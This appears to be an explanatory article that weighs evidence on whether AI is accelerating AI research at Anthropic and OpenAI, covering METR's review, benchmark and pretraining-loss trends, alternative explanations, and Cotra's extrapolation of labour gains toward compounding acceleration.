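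METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed.

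Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other measures of progress during development, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could speed up other developers. That is plausible, since a rival would benefit from knowing which methods worked, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

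Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August, the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, in the private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

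### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than others did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in a LessWrong comment (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed a similar change only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's change to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time, so perhaps Anthropic's came from reinforcement learning too.

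Earlier data support part of this. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. METR's account is also consistent with that part, since METR thinks factors other than AI were important at first. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later, and most of METR's evidence on that is secret.

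The shape of the change is also uncertain, because METR's graph has so few models that a one-off jump is hard to tell apart from a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted the graph and found that it also fits well with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If so, the jump came partly from building a bigger model, and the continuing acceleration is smaller than METR's main figure.

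### A sevenfold change in pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models in a post, "Perplexity and Intelligence". He proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that this was urgent enough to justify showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

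The record covers the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same code from OpenAI's codebase, which the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Until early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between at each step, fell by 2 per cent a year before the change and by 14 per cent a year after it.

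This need not mean that AI had made OpenAI's research seven times as fast. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. If two years of work and a backlog of unused computing power go into one model, the loss will drop sharply even if people did all the research at their usual pace. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up, but there are too few models since February to tell.

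Pachocki expects AI's larger effect to come in the future. He thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

Pretraining loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same point about loss and publishes Anthropic's own curve.

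Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models broke from its trend while two capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. Alternatively, the indices may have become less sensitive. METR found Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly saturated, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure in public models.

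### Which capabilities the measures cover

| Measure | Reported change | What else could explain it | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, Anthropic | 8-fold since 2024 | Longer or less useful code | Task knowledge |
| Self-reported output, Anthropic | 4-fold in March 2026 | Misjudged speed, low-value work | Task knowledge |
| Task success, OpenAI | From 23% to 46% in seven months | Changes in which tasks people hand over | Task knowledge |
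| Benchmark index, Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Late adoption of reasoning training | Mostly task knowledge |
| Pretraining loss, OpenAI | 7.1 times the earlier rate | A delayed increase in scale | Possibly general intelligence |

The evidence is strongest for task knowledge. Agents have become much better at writing research code and running experiments, and anecdotes are consistent with the measurements. For example, several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers with their experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. The Anthropic test in which Claude speeds up training code is also evidence of this improvement.

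Loss might be some evidence of general intelligence, because a model that reaches a lower loss from the same data and computing power has learned more efficiently. But OpenAI's record plots loss against time, so it doesn't separate more efficient learning from larger training runs or better data. The test text is also all code, so training on more code would be enough to lower the loss.

None of these measures shows whether AI systems are getting better at choosing goals. OpenAI found that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents wrote. This shows that people rarely delegate such planning, but not how well agents would do it. Anthropic's test of next steps in research comes closer, but a person had already chosen the problem. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, which would have shown something about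 what the whole loop is directed toward. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

These measurements also don't cover empirical science outside computing. All the tasks run on computers, so no agent had to wait for a cell culture or a clinical trial. Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, biologists may not be making discoveries any faster.

### Cotra's extrapolation

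In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. Training compute has not grown faster than before, so algorithms must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
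2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments has not grown faster either, labour must have risen by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes even more labour. By October the figure may have been about 10.

Cotra notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls. If better models speed up researchers further, the gains compound, and an extrapolation that Cotra calls "naive" reaches superintelligence within a year.

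The first two steps follow from their assumptions, but they magnify any error in the starting number. The table applies these steps to METR's range of estimates, assuming that algorithms and training compute each account for half of ordinary progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall acceleration | Acceleration of algorithms | Labour gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
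| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 4.8 | 23 |

The published benchmark data are therefore compatible with a labour gain of 1.4 to 23. If AI caused only 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold acceleration, the labour gain needed falls from 7.8 to about 6. The polls provide little independent support because people have judged their own speed so badly.

The second step also assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If σ between labour and experimental compute were 0.5, extra labour could at most double research output, which is not enough to make algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast. If METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration, then either σ is higher than 0.5 or AI has made the experiments themselves cheaper or more informative. This is some evidence against the view that a chip shortage will soon stop the loop.

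The extrapolation depends most on compounding, for which there is little evidence so far. Compounding would make the trend keep getting steeper, whereas a trend that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight has accelerated only once. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic's public scores have been roughly linear since the change. Growth in code output has also slowed. By Kwa's figures, output rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter of 2026, a factor of 2.3, and then to 8 times in the second, a factor of 1.4.

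Anthropic also kept adding staff and chips during the period. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without that growth, and METR's measurement can't show whether it would. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent. OpenAI expects the tasks that AI is worst at to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. Agents still fail at three quarters of the tasks that involve writing code to serve models, which leaves people a lot to do.

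Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

Anthropic's next few models should help decide between the explanations. Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If the company was only late to adopt reasoning training, the rate should stay near 29 or fall as the easy gains run out. If AI's contribution is compounding, the rate should keep rising even when training compute grows no faster than before.
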